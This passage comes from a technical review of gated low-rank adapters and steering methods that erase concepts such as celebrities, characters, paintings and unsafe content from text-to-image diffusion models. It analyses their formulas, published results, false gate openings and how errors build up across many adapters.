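The program measures the prompt's squared distance from each cluster's centre, scaled by the cluster's spread, and divides it by a radius within which about 95% of that cluster's target prompts fall. The smallest of these ratios is r, and the gate is σ((1 − r)/0.2). Suppose a cluster has standard deviations of 1 and 2 along two axes and a radius of 6. A prompt 2 from the centre along both axes has a squared distance of 2²/1² + 2²/2² = 5, so its r is 0.83 and its gate is about 0.70. A prompt 4 from the centre along the first axis only has an r of 2.67 and a gate of about 0.0002.

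The mixture weights then route the prompt between clusters. They are the probabilities that the prompt belongs to each cluster. They always sum to one, so a prompt far from every cluster, such as one about a kitchen, might still get a weight of 0.9 for the nearest one. The weights therefore can't replace the gate.

A small network turns these weights, together with a learned label for the layer, into the core:

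C(z) = I + 0.5 R(z)

where R is a matrix scaled to a norm of about one. If C were exactly the identity matrix I, the adapter would be a standard LoRA. At rank 8, which the method uses for unsafe content, I has a norm of 2.83, so the correction is at most about 18% of its size. The core depends on the prompt only through the mixture weights, so two prompts with the same weights get the same update before gating.

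For training, a language model rewrites each unsafe prompt into a safe one that keeps the rest of the scene. The adapted model learns to respond to the unsafe prompt as the original model responds to the safe one. A second loss, with half the weight of the first, keeps the adapted model's response to the safe prompt unchanged.

### Results on unsafe content

Gong and colleagues erased seven unsafe categories from Stable Diffusion v1.5, one at a time, and ran a safety classifier on the generated images. Averaged over the seven categories, it flagged 33.1% of images from the unedited model, 6.1% with MACE, 5.0% with an ungated method called Prototype-Guided and 4.6% with their own method. The abstract reports a 7.95% gain over the best rival, but that is a relative figure. The absolute difference is 0.4 percentage points, or about 11 of 2,800 images, and Prototype-Guided did better on hate,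 harassment and shocking content.

The lead in preservation is clearer. On everyday captions, the FID was 22.6, compared with 26.5 for Prototype-Guided, and the CLIP score was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for Prototype-Guided and 28.6 for the unedited model. As in GRACE's test, though, these captions barely measure the effect on harmless images close to the erased content.

An ablation compared the adaptive core with simpler versions.

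| Version | Sexual images flagged | Violent images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 55.0% | 39.5% |
| Standard LoRA | 4.8% | 15.3% |
| Core uses only the most likely cluster | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Core rescales channels without mixing them | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Complete method | 0.0% | 5.5% |

A fixed adapter removed more than 90% of the sexual images but only about 60% of the violent ones. The objection to a single update is therefore much stronger for violence, which has the most clusters, than for nudity.

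None of these versions removes the gate, and Gong and colleagues report no preservation scores for them. The closest test to a gate ablation, run on violence, varied the share of target prompts inside each cluster's radius. A larger share widens the radius, so the gate opens for more prompts.

| Share inside the radius | Violent images flagged | FID, everyday captions | CLIP score, everyday captions |
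|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.8% | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| 95% | 5.5% | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| 97.5% | 5.3% | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| 100% | 5.5% | 24.1 | 25.3 |

Widening the radius beyond 95% barely increased erasure and steadily worsened the match between images and captions. The gate's boundary clearly affects spillover, but without a run that fixes the gate at 1, it is unclear how much of the method's good preservation comes from the gate and how much from training on safe prompts.

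The method also works on newer architectures. In FLUX, it attaches to the layers where text and image tokens attend to each other. Under three kinds of attack, the classifier flagged an average of 14% of images from the adapted FLUX and 49% from the original.

*HyperErase* (2026) also criticizes single frozen adapters. It goes further than adjusting a shared adapter by training a second network that generates a new set of LoRA weights from each prompt's text.

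### A gate that is fixed for each concept

The word "gated" can also describe something much simpler. Carter (2025), in *ACE*, proposes Attentional Concept Erasure, whose abstract promises "a gated low-rank adaptation". (Two other erasure methods from 2025 also use the acronym ACE.) The method section describes no low-rank adapter like those in LoRA or SPM. Instead, it rescales the keys and values of selected words:

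K′ = K ⊙ (1 − m gᵀ), V′ = V ⊙ (1 − m gᵀ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The mask m has one entry for each token and marks those that belong to the target, such as "car". The vector g has one entry for each dimension of the keys and values, which sets the fraction of that dimension to remove. If the key for "car" is (2, 3, 1) and g is (1, 0, 0.5), the new key is (0, 3, 0.5).

Carter calculates the vector g once for each concept from the difference between the attention layers' outputs with and without the target, then fine-tunes it. The prompt matters only through the mask. If no token is marked, the keys and values stay unchanged, but if "car" is marked, the same g applies to every prompt about cars. The gate is therefore an on-off switch for particular words, combined with a fixed filter, and has nothing like CPE's learned score or the distance in Gaussian Core LoRA.

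Carter fine-tunes the model on paraphrases such as "a four-wheeled motorized vehicle" so that it will not draw a car when the prompt omits the word "car". But if the mask marks only the target's name, g has no effect on such a prompt, and fine-tuning g cannot change the result. Any improvement would have to come from the other fine-tuned parameters, which include normalisation settings throughout the U-Net. Those changes are ungated and affect every image.

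In Carter's test with 100 celebrities, a face recogniser identified the targets in 15% of images with the calculated gates alone, 8% after fine-tuning without the descriptive prompts, and 1.2% with the full method. The paper gives these figures in prose without the supporting tables. Based on these figures, fine-tuning matters a great deal, but they do not separate the effects of the gate vectors and the ungated changes.

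## Many adapters in one model

A service that has to stop a model from drawing one cartoon character usually has others to block too, and may also want to block some celebrities, artists and nudity. SPM, GLoCE and CPE all make a separate module for each target, but they differ in how they handle several modules on the same layer.

### Adding the adapters or choosing one

SPM adds them, each scaled by its own gate. With the regulators as the rows of a matrix R and the erasing signals as the columns of a matrix S, the layer computes

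y = Wx + S Γ R x

where Γ has the gates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every gate were 1, this would be an ordinary LoRA whose rank equals the number of adapters.

Adapters can be added in any order, so a service can add or drop one without retraining the rest. But Lyu and colleagues train each adapter alone, with an anchoring loss that penalises only the changes that adapter makes, so training doesn't account for how adapters affect each other.

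When many adapters are partly open on an unrelated prompt, their combined effect depends on the directions in which they push the layer's output. Suppose 20 adapters are each one-fifth open, and each would move the output by one unit if fully open. If all 20 push in the same direction, the output moves by 4 units. If they push at right angles to each other, it moves by only √20 × 0.2, or about 0.9 units. Adapters that erase cartoon characters are likely to overlap somewhat in direction, because each learns to push away from a cartoon character towards an empty prompt.

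Adapters with very different targets combine cleanly in the published samples. Given a prompt for a comic of Snoopy sailing, the adapter for "comic" turned a multi-panel strip into a single picture of Snoopy, and adding Snoopy's adapter left only the sea scene. Two adapters that each erase a single painting also interfered little. With both *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* and *The Starry Night* erased, Monet's *Water Lilies* scored 0.89 on the copy-detection measure SSCD, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 when only one of the two was erased.

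For each image token, Lee and colleagues' GLoCE applies only the module with the highest gate instead of adding the effects of all the modules. CPE applies the same rule to prompt tokens. Fifty summed adapters with gates of 0.01 could have half the effect of one open adapter, while under GLoCE's rule the token would get 1% of one module's effect. Different tokens can use different modules, so GLoCE can erase both faces from a picture of two target celebrities.

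The rule compares gates whose thresholds come from different anchors. The gate in the conference version is nearly on-off, so two modules that opened on the same face would both have gates of almost exactly 1, and the choice between them would be close to arbitrary. This probably matters little, since either module would replace most of what the layer had computed for that face. The more serious limit is that the rule does not prevent false openings. Choosing the module with the highest gate removes the summed residue, but if any one of 50 gates opens by mistake, the highest gate will still be high.

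### How small errors add up

If each adapter's gate opens wrongly on 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, then in a model with 50 adapters at least one gate opens on about 39% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With 100 adapters, at least one opens on about 63%. To hold that figure to 1% with 100 adapters, each gate could open wrongly on only about one prompt in 10,000.

These figures are illustrative, because real gates are not independent. SPM's gates for Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob all measure closeness in the same CLIP space, so a prompt about another cartoon animal raises all three, and a prompt about a tax form raises none of them much. Shared names have the same effect. The 50 celebrities that Lee and colleagues erased include Jennifer Aniston and Jennifer Lawrence, and the 100 they wanted to keep include Jennifer Connelly. If each name is one token, SPM's rule for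 shared words would open the gates for Aniston and Lawrence at least halfway on a prompt that names Connelly.

If 50 gates each open wrongly on 1% of prompts, there is on average one wrong opening for every two prompts. Correlation between the gates' errors doesn't change this average, but it concentrates the wrong openings in fewer prompts. If all 50 gates always failed together, only 1% of prompts would be affected, but 50 adapters would act on each. If no two gates ever failed together, 50% of prompts would be affected. Real gates fall somewhere in between, and most of the affected prompts will be about neighbours of the targets.

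The adapters also have to be tested together, because testing gates one at a time is a weak check. A gate that makes no mistakes on 600 prompts could still have a true error rate of about 0.5%, and 50 independent gates with that rate would wrongly affect about 22% of prompts.

### SPM with one, two and three characters

Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then Snoopy and Mickey, then Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob. The table gives the FID between each edited model's images and the original model's.

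| Method | Pikachu, 1 erased | Pikachu, 2 erased | Pikachu, 3 erased | Legislator, 1 erased | Legislator, 2 erased | Legislator, 3 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 72.18 | 114.25 | 137.23 | 55.18 | 64.74 | 73.96 |
| Concept Ablation | 71.22 | 105.43 | 102.79 | 55.74 | 56.17 | 55.72 |
| Selective Amnesia | 42.95 | 129.52 | 167.79 | 47.42 | 151.94 | 185.29 |
| SPM | 18.61 | 26.69 | 33.19 | 7.40 | 16.03 | 20.66 |

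With three characters erased, SPM still has far less spillover than the other methods, about a quarter of ESD's on Pikachu. But its spillover grows with each adapter. From one erased character to three, SPM's FID rose by 78% for Pikachu and nearly tripled for the legislator, while Concept Ablation's FID for the legislator barely changed.

FID on everyday captions missed this growth almost entirely, rising only from 13.24 to 13.26.

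The separate Mickey experiment makes it possible to compare each adapter alone with the pair.

| Images of | Snoopy's adapter alone | Mickey's adapter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpongeBob | 30.75 | 36.02 | 36.52 |
| Pikachu | 18.61 | 25.62 | 26.69 |
| Dog | 10.11 | 7.40 | 13.45 |
| Legislator | 7.40 | 10.67 | 16.03 |

For the two cartoon characters, the two adapters together did hardly more damage than Mickey's adapter alone. For the dog and the legislator, they did clearly more than either adapter alone, and the legislator's FID came close to the sum of the two. Damage therefore built up most for concepts far from the targets, which each adapter alone had barely affected. FID may be part of the reason, since once Pikachu's pictures have drifted to a different but ordinary set, further drift may add little to the score. The comparison also depends on both experiments having used the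 same Mickey adapter, which is uncertain because their scores for Mickey differ.

Extra adapters also strengthened the erasure. Snoopy's CLIP error rate rose from 20.12% with one adapter to 25.75% with three, and Mickey's rose from 39.50% to 44.50% when SpongeBob's adapter was added. ESD still erased all three characters more thoroughly by this measure, with rates between 60% and 86%.

Lyu and colleagues report measured scores for up to three erased characters. They also erased 20 Disney characters one after another, but show only sample images of the results. In those samples, ESD's pictures of other things drifted towards similar, nearly empty backgrounds, while SPM's kept their subjects. The scores aren't enough to predict how 20 adapters would perform, because the legislator's FID rose unevenly, by 8.6 with the second character and by 4.6 with the third.

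### Fifty celebrities at once

Lee and colleagues tested GLoCE on many more targets, erasing 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generating images from prompts that each named one person, style or character. The table gives KID multiplied by 100.

| Method | Targets recognised | Other celebrities recognised | KID, other celebrities | KID, art styles | KID, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
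| Unedited model | 91.35% | 90.86% | – | – | – |
| FMN | 59.98% | 56.00% | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| ESD-u | 21.20% | 28.16% | 8.99 | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| UCE | 0.09% | 34.42% | 1.43 | 5.59 | 3.31 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GLoCE | 0.95% | 88.38% | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

GLoCE's recognition accuracy on the other celebrities fell by 2.48 points, or about 62 of 2,500 images. If each of 50 gates had independently opened by mistake on 1% of images, at least one module would have acted on 39% of them. Recognition accuracy is only an indirect measure of how often gates open by mistake, but the art styles hardly changed, which fits the idea that these mistakes happen mostly on concepts similar to the targets.

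GLoCE's spillover also seems to grow little with the number of targets. On prompts that paired a target with another celebrity, it preserved the other person about as often with 50 targets as with one. Much of this is due to the gate, since removing it lowered preservation by about 20 points in the 50-target test. The single-target tests used only 150 prompts each, so they could miss a difference of a point or two.

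CPE reached almost the same result with a learned prompt gate, with 88.26% of the other celebrities and 0.37% of the targets still recognised. The comparison is reasonable because the two papers report identical scores for their shared baselines. On prompts that name one person, gating on image features gave no clear advantage over gating on the text.

Ungated methods can also reach this scale. Li and colleagues erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities with their weight edit, SPEED, and four other ungated methods, including UCE and MACE. In their test, the detector recognised 89.66% of the remaining celebrities in the unedited model's images.

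| Celebrities erased | UCE, others recognised | MACE, others recognised | SPEED, others recognised | SPEED, targets recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.19% | 87.73% | 89.09% | 1.81% |
| 50 | 31.94% | 84.31% | 88.48% | 3.46% |
| 100 | 20.92% | 80.20% | 85.54% | 5.87% |

UCE balances erasing against preserving in a single formula. Li and colleagues prove that this leaves some error on the concepts it should preserve, and they argue that the error accumulates as more concepts are erased. SPEED confines its edit to directions that the preserved concepts don't use, but each additional concept to preserve leaves fewer such directions.

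With 50 celebrities erased, SPEED lost 1.18 points and GLoCE lost 2.48, though the prompts and image counts differ. SPEED's list of concepts to preserve also appears to include the 100 celebrities used in the test, whereas GLoCE uses three similar celebrities per target as anchors. Even so, the result weakens the case that erasing many concepts requires a gate.

### Running time and folding into the weights

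Each SPM adapter adds 0.15 seconds per image, so 20 adapters double the generation time from 3 seconds to 6. Fifty would take 10.5 seconds and 100 would take 18.

Most of that time probably comes from running many small modules one after another, rather than from arithmetic. In a layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs, one SPM adapter adds only about 0.3% to the multiplications, yet each adapter lengthens generation by 5%. Stacking the adapters into the matrices S and R might save much of the time. With prompt gates, the program computes the gates before it starts denoising, so it could also skip every adapter whose gate falls below a cut-off. This would give SPM the threshold it lacks, but it might skip an adapter that a paraphrased prompt needs.

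Lee and colleagues report that 50 celebrity modules for GLoCE add 4.99 million parameters, or 0.55% of Stable Diffusion v1.4, and take 1.67 hours to set up. They call the extra computation negligible, but in their efficiency study they measured memory and set-up time, not the time per image. The gates do add little arithmetic. Fifty gates need 50 dot products per token, which is 32,000 multiplications in a 640-dimensional layer, or about 8% of the number needed to multiply the token by a full 640-by-640 matrix.

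An ungated adapter adds no computation at generation time, because its owner can fold it into W. SPM's adapters can't be folded in this way, because their gates change with the prompt and S Γ R is therefore not a fixed matrix. For example, if a layer has a single weight of 1 and its adapter subtracts 1 when the gate is open, prompts about Snoopy need a total weight of 0 and all other prompts need a weight of 1. No fixed weight works for both. Folding the adapter in with its gate at 1 would make it an ungated edit, a gate at 0 would restore the original model, and a gate at 0.5 would half-erase Snoopy and halve the layer's output for everything else.

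With a prompt gate, the program could merge the adapters temporarily by computing W + S Γ R once for each prompt, using it for every denoising step and then restoring W. Merging 20 adapters into the 640-by-640 layer takes about as much arithmetic as multiplying 20 vectors by W, far less than the layer's normal work if it covers a 32-by-32 grid of image features and so processes 1,024 vectors at every step. This doesn't work when a server handles several prompts in one batch with shared weights, or for GLoCE, whose gates differ from token to token and depend on features that don't exist until the layer runs.

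### Moving adapters to other models

An SPM adapter fits any model whose layers have the same shapes. Lyu and colleagues trained adapters on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and attached them unchanged to v1.5 and to three popular community models from the same family (Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8). Their evidence is sample images. With the cat adapter attached, cats vanished or turned into people, but the people often had cat ears, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the models' tendency to draw "cat ears" on humans. The nudity adapter needed twice its normal strength on community models, so a transferred adapter may need adjusting for each model.

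Transferring an adapter to a new model avoids retraining it, which takes 1.2 hours per concept for SPM. Transfer saves less time compared with faster methods. GLoCE's modules take about two minutes per concept to compute for a new model, and SPEED can erase 100 celebrities in five seconds.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX pose a harder problem. They are flow-matching transformers, which learn to predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards a finished image along a nearly straight path, instead of the noise. Lee and colleagues recomputed GLoCE for Stable Diffusion 3 and erased one celebrity at a time from prompts that named two people.

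| Method | Obama erased: Obama recognised | Obama erased: other celebrity recognised | Queen Elizabeth erased: Queen recognised | Queen Elizabeth erased: other celebrity recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2.41% | 2.47% | 14.71% | 35.29% |
| LEACE | 8.43% | 40.96% | 15.69% | 29.41% |
| GLoCE | 9.64% | 75.90% | 8.82% | 74.51% |

GLoCE preserved the other person far better than either ungated method. But it did worse on both measures here than on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where it preserved the other person in about 95% of images and left the target recognisable in 2% or fewer. The percentages imply that each test used only about 80 to 100 images. Each test also erased only one target, so the results can't show whether errors accumulate.

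GRACE and Gaussian Core LoRA both cut unsafe images by more than half on FLUX, so gated adapters can suppress unsafe content in flow-matching transformers. A good deal of unsafe content still remained in both tests.

FLUX.1-schnell, the version in GRACE's test, is also a few-step model, distilled to produce an image in one to four steps instead of the usual 28 to 50. *Haste Makes Waste?* (October 2026) finds that such models are often less safe than the slower models they come from. It also finds that existing erasure methods work much less well on them, whether the concept is erased before distillation, erased afterwards, or erased by transferring the edit from the slower model. The methods tested were ESD, UCE and EraseAnything (a LoRA method built for flow-matching models), none of which has a gate. The paper's own method, DICE, adapts the erasure training to the distilled model and reduced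 the unsafe rate on FLUX.1-schnell to 4.6%, compared with at least 16.1% for the earlier methods. The paper's prompts differ from GRACE's, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

Their explanation of the failures is relevant to gated adapters too. A slight change to a few-step model's weights or latent can drastically alter its next update, so the small effects that leak through many nearly closed gates could do more harm than they do over 50 small steps. Distillation also rotates and lengthens the direction that separates the target from an empty prompt. An SPM adapter learns its erasing signal from that direction in the slower model, so it may push the wrong way after transfer. GLoCE would also need new settings, because on Stable Diffusion v1.4 it collects its tokens from steps 10 to 20 of a 50-step generation, which a four-step model doesn't have.

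## When the gate opens on the wrong input

Each adapter a service adds brings another gate that can open by mistake. A gate may open on a harmless prompt that shares a word with the target's name or describes something that only resembles the target. It may also open on a prompt that names the target without producing a picture of it. Even when a gate opens correctly, the adapter can change the wrong part of the picture.

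### Shared words

SPM's token score is the share of the target's words that appear in the prompt. If each word is one token, a prompt for a delivery van matches half of "Van Gogh", so the gate for that target opens at least halfway. The doubling that Lyu and colleagues recommend for artistic styles would raise the gate to at least 1, the full strength that SPM uses for a cartoon character. Both figures are inferred from the published formula, not reported by Lyu and colleagues.

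The same problem affects longer names. Lyu and colleagues also erase single paintings, and a prompt for "the harbour at night" contains two of the three words in *The Starry Night*. The score counts all tokens equally, so a common word opens the gate as far as a distinctive one. Weighting tokens by rarity would help. If "Gogh" counted nine times as much as "van", the token score for the delivery van prompt would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

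A half-open gate won't necessarily ruin the image, because the regulator may barely respond to the word "van" in "white delivery van". CLIP encodes the word differently there than it does after "in the style of".

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the distance between encodings measures similarity better than shared tokens do. Their samples are consistent with this, since "mouse" largely survives the erasure of Mickey and other names containing "man" largely survive the erasure of Batman. But these samples may not test the token score. If the erased name is just "Mickey", it shares no token with "mouse", and if "Batman" is a single token, it shares none with a name like "Superman". The token score would be zero in both cases. Even if distance is the better measure, a high token score alone still opens the gate.

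### Naming the target without depicting it

A prompt gate can't depend on what the model would have drawn. In SPM's failure case, the prompt named Mickey, so the adapter changed the picture even though the original model had not drawn him.

A gate that opens on the wrong input does users little harm if the service would not have given them Mickey anyway, but it matters more when a name has another meaning. For example, if "Picasso" is one token, a prompt for the Picasso triggerfish, a reef fish, would fully open the gate of an adapter that erases Picasso's style.

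GLoCE should better handle prompts that name the target without depicting it, because its gate scores image tokens, and few tokens should score highly in a picture without the target. Its main test can't confirm this, because Lee and colleagues filtered out all such prompts.

### The right prompt but the wrong face

That test also left out SPM. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* includes it, again with prompts that each name a target and another celebrity. The figures are the percentages of images in which the detector recognised each person.

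| Target erased | Target, SPM | Target, GLoCE | Other celebrity, SPM | Other celebrity, GLoCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kendrick | 0.00 | 1.33 | 43.33 | 94.67 |
| Elon Musk | 58.00 | 0.67 | 72.67 | 95.33 |
| Bill Clinton | 5.33 | 0.00 | 58.00 | 95.33 |

Every prompt names the target, so SPM's gate, which applies to the whole picture, should be fully open. SPM lost the other person in 27% to 57% of images, while GLoCE did so in about 5%. MACE, which has no gate, preserved the other person better than SPM for two of the three targets. SPM preserved the other person best in the Musk test, but it also left Musk recognisable in more than half of those images, so weak erasure may partly explain that result.

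This supports the argument for token gates on prompts with two people. SPM's regulator responds differently at different locations, but that did not make up for having a single gate value for the whole image.

### Minnie Mouse and the limits of a concept

When Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey, the SPM adapter also damaged images of Minnie. Both of SPM's safeguards are weakest for concepts this similar to the erased one. If the erased name were "Mickey Mouse", the shared surname would also raise the token score to at least 0.5.

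Lyu and colleagues leave open whether this counts as an error. They ask whether erasure should remove only the character as a whole or also his iconic attributes, such as the round black ears. They saw a similar effect when they tested Snoopy's adapter on encodings close to Snoopy that match no phrase. The adapter removed both Snoopy and broader visual patterns associated with him.

Opening the gate on a prompt for Minnie could be considered an error because she is a different character, and a user who asks for her has not asked for Mickey. Lyu and colleagues list the two separately among 20 Disney characters to erase, which fits this view. The opposing argument is that the ears are much of what makes a picture look like Mickey, so a model that still draws them on Minnie has kept much of what the erasure was meant to remove.

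The choice depends on why the service is erasing the concept. A studio that wants its character designs out of the model may be glad to have Minnie erased too. An actor who asks a service not to draw him has no claim over the faces of people who look like him, so the argument from shared features is much weaker for celebrities.

In *SELECT*, Zhang and colleagues propose a criterion that could settle some cases. They look for concepts in the target's category that lack its defining attributes, then steer the target towards one of them and list the others for protection. By this criterion Pikachu would be protected, but Minnie probably would not, because she shares Mickey's ears. Someone still has to decide which attributes define the target.

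Published scores also depend on whether a test treats Minnie as a version of Mickey. When erasing Mickey damages images of Minnie, the damage counts as thorough erasure if the test treats her as a version of him, and as spillover if it lists her among the concepts to keep.

### Erasing one painting without its painter

The most precise erasures Lyu and colleagues report are of single paintings. The table gives SSCD copy-detection scores after they erased *The Starry Night*. A higher score means the image is closer to the one the original model generates.

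| Prompt | SSCD |
|---|---|
| *The Starry Night* | 0.09 |
| *Café Terrace at Night* by Van Gogh | 0.87 |
| *Sunflowers* by Van Gogh | 0.84 |
| *Girl with a Pearl Earring* by Vermeer | 0.98 |
| *Water Lilies* by Monet | 0.94 |

The erased painting almost vanished, while two others by the same artist stayed close to the originals. Those two still changed more than the paintings by Vermeer and Monet, and so did Hokusai's other prints after *The Great Wave* was erased.

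In the same test, *Café Terrace at Night* scored slightly higher than *Sunflowers*, even though it shares the word "night" with the erased title and *Sunflowers* shares no word with it. If each word is one token and the adapter's target name is just the title, the token score for *Café Terrace at Night* would be at least one-third. One pair of paintings is weak evidence, but it suggests that a partly open gate may do little harm when the regulator does not respond strongly.

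Famous paintings are probably easier to isolate than characters. The model has memorised them, so a distinctive title produces much the same picture each time, whereas Mickey appears in many poses and settings. Lyu and colleagues give no scores for other methods on this test, so it's unclear how much of the precision is due to SPM.

### The neighbour gap in GLoCE

GLoCE sets its threshold using three concepts that resemble the target, and it preserved celebrities it was not meant to erase well. The Neighbor-Aware study, from March 2026, tests GLoCE on dog breeds and flowers, where neighbours can differ only in fine detail. It reports that erasing a concept also suppresses concepts close to it in meaning, an effect it calls a "neighbor gap".

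The researchers require that prompts for a neighbour produce nearly the same distribution of images as before. They check this mainly by running a classifier on the images, and do not express the gap as a single number. They selected 34 kinds of flower and 94 dog breeds that Stable Diffusion v1.4 could draw consistently, then generated 25 images of each. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased concept and the remaining ones. NLCE is the researchers' own method.

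| Concept erased | Target, SPM | Target, GLoCE | Target, NLCE | Others, SPM | Others, GLoCE | Others, NLCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 4% | 32% | 0% | 68.97% | 78.91% | 82.06% |
| Camellia | 28% | 92% | 12% | 69.09% | 78.55% | 84.24% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 8% | 84% | 16% | 60.43% | 74.49% | 79.13% |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 12% | 28% | 0% | 60.77% | 73.59% | 75.91% |

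GLoCE lost 21% to 26% of the images that should have survived, and left the target recognisable in 28% to 92% of images. The camellia results are hard to explain by false openings alone. The classifier still recognised 92% of the camellias but only 79% of the other flowers, although a gate built to detect camellias should open most often on them.

The scoring may exaggerate the damage. The unedited model scores exactly 100% on every concept, which is unlikely for raw accuracy, since the dog classifier is only 97.3% accurate. The researchers may have kept only images that the classifier recognised, or scored each method against the original model's results. A method that redrew every dog differently but equally well could then score lower.

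SPM's results add to the doubt about the classifier's rejection rates. When SPM erased the bluetick, its CLIP score was 34.99, compared with 34.98 for the unedited model, yet the classifier rejected 39% of the other dogs. The similar CLIP scores don't show that those dogs were fine, because CLIP may miss differences between breeds. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the size of the gap.

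### How NLCE tries to protect neighbours

For each target, NLCE searches a large pool of names, such as Wikipedia titles, for the closest concepts. It drops abstract and obscure names, then ranks the rest by how much the model's images of them resemble its images of the target. The method multiplies the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers by

P = (I − βP_tar) + γ P_nbr P_tar

P_tar keeps the part of a vector along the target's directions, and P_nbr keeps the part along the neighbours' directions. The first term removes the target part, and the second adds back whatever was removed that also lies along the neighbours' directions. The numbers β and γ set how much to remove and how much to restore.

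In two dimensions, let the target lie along (1, 0) and a neighbour along (0.6, 0.8), with β and γ both 1. Removal alone turns the neighbour into (0, 0.8). The second term adds (0.22, 0.29), giving (0.22, 1.09). The neighbour recovers about a third of what it lost along the first axis but is now too strong along the second. The target becomes (0.36, 0.48), a weaker vector that points in the neighbour's direction.

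The program then finds image regions that still attend strongly to the target's words, weakens that attention, and sets the features there to zero. This requires running the U-Net twice at each denoising step.

NLCE preserved 2 to 6 points more of the other images than GLoCE, closing 9% to 27% of the measured gap. Its advantage in removing the target was larger. On the test with two celebrities, the methods performed almost equally, and NLCE preserved the other person in 93% to 97% of images.

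NLCE did much better when it erased ten concepts at once. It preserved 91.90% of the other dogs and 91.83% of the other flowers, compared with about 78% and 79% for GLoCE. It even protected other breeds better after erasing ten concepts than after erasing one, which may be because the version for many targets also has a prompt gate based on SPM's. This gate applies the matrix for a concept only if the prompt names the concept or closely matches it.

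The researchers' sensitivity test suggests that this gate provided most of the protection for the retained images. Changing γ, the strength with which the neighbours' directions are added back, from 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.2 left the retained accuracy at exactly 91.90% for dogs and 91.83% for flowers. If adding those directions back had protected the images, the scores should have changed at least slightly.

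Shared words can cause errors in the automatic search for neighbours as well as in the gate. For the dog breed "Chow", the search returned names such as Chi-Chi's, Wendy Choo and Lily Chou-Chou, and the erasure failed. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" returned the Pomeranian, the Welsh Corgi and other dogs. The list for Bluetick was mostly hounds, but it included the cartoon character Huckleberry Hound.

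### Removing shared directions before computing the gate

In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature gate opens on the wrong input. Their method, published in October, uses activation steering rather than an adapter. It changes the outputs of the cross-attention layers while the image forms, with no training and no change to the weights.

RASteer modifies an earlier steering method, CASteer, which runs the model on pairs of prompts with and without the target. The difference between the average outputs, scaled to length 1, gives a direction f for each layer and denoising step. At every location in the image, CASteer changes the output c to

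c′ = c − β max(f · c, 0) f

where β sets the strength. The gate, max(f · c, 0), is zero if the output points away from the target and grows in proportion if it points towards it.

At the default threshold, this gate opened on 65% of activations from concepts that should survive and missed 21% of those from the target. Raising the threshold reduced false openings but increased missed ones, as it did in GLoCE's threshold sweep. The 65% is less extreme than it sounds because, if the default threshold is zero, as the formula implies, a gate would open on half of unrelated activations spread evenly around zero. Many of the false openings may also have little effect, because the change grows with f · c.

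RASteer collects the directions of the concepts to retain and computes o, the fraction of the squared length of the direction f that lies in their span. It removes a fraction 1 − o of the part of f in that span, rescales the result to length 1, and uses it for both the gate and the steering.

For example, suppose f is (0.6, 0.8) and the only retained concept lies along (1, 0). The overlap o is 0.6² = 0.36, so RASteer removes 64% of the first component. After rescaling, the direction is (0.26, 0.97). The gate for the retained concept's activation (1, 0) falls from 0.6 to 0.26, while the gate for an activation along f falls only from 1 to 0.93. Removing the shared part completely would reduce the retained concept's gate to 0, but it would also reduce the gate for an activation along f to 0.8.

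Like latent anchoring, this rule gives the closest neighbours the least protection. If o were 0.9, RASteer would remove only a tenth of the shared part, and the gate for a retained activation along that part would fall only from 0.95 to 0.94. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a large overlap leaves little of the direction for erasure.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 by erasing Snoopy. The FIDs measure the change from the original model's images.

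| Method | Snoopy recognised by CLIP | FID, Mickey | FID, SpongeBob | FID, Pikachu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.3% | – | – | – |
| SPM | 77.5% | 36 | 43 | 23 |
| CASteer | 35.0% | 180 | 135 | 66 |
| RASteer | 10.8% | 82 | 84 | 46 |

RASteer's FIDs were 30% to 54% lower than CASteer's, and it also removed Snoopy more often. SPM changed the neighbours least, but CLIP still detected Snoopy in more than three-quarters of its images. An adapter that has little effect on its target will usually have little effect on neighbours too, so SPM's low FIDs are not good evidence that its gate is more precise.

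The improvement carried over only partly to Stable Diffusion v2.1, where RASteer's FIDs for Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu were 113, 119 and 69, compared with 128, 118 and 54 for CASteer. RASteer still erased Snoopy more thoroughly, with 17.5% of images recognised as Snoopy, compared with 44.6% for CASteer.

Wu and colleagues had told RASteer to retain the three characters used in these tests, so the results show how well it protects neighbours that someone has listed. After both methods had erased nudity, RASteer's FID on everyday captions was 17.47, compared with 17.84 for CASteer. Its LPIPS, which measures the perceptual difference between paired images, was 13% lower. Wu and colleagues warn that concepts poorly represented in the retained set may still be degraded.

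## When the gate stays shut on a target prompt

A gate can also make the opposite error, as Wu and colleagues found for CASteer, whose gate missed 21% of the target's activations.

A target concept can still appear after erasure either because the gate stays shut or because the adapter acts but changes the image too little. Lowering the gate's threshold can help only in the first case, where strengthening the adapter does little because the gate is nearly closed, at 0.02 for example. A stronger adapter can help once the gate is open.

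### Telling the two kinds of leak apart

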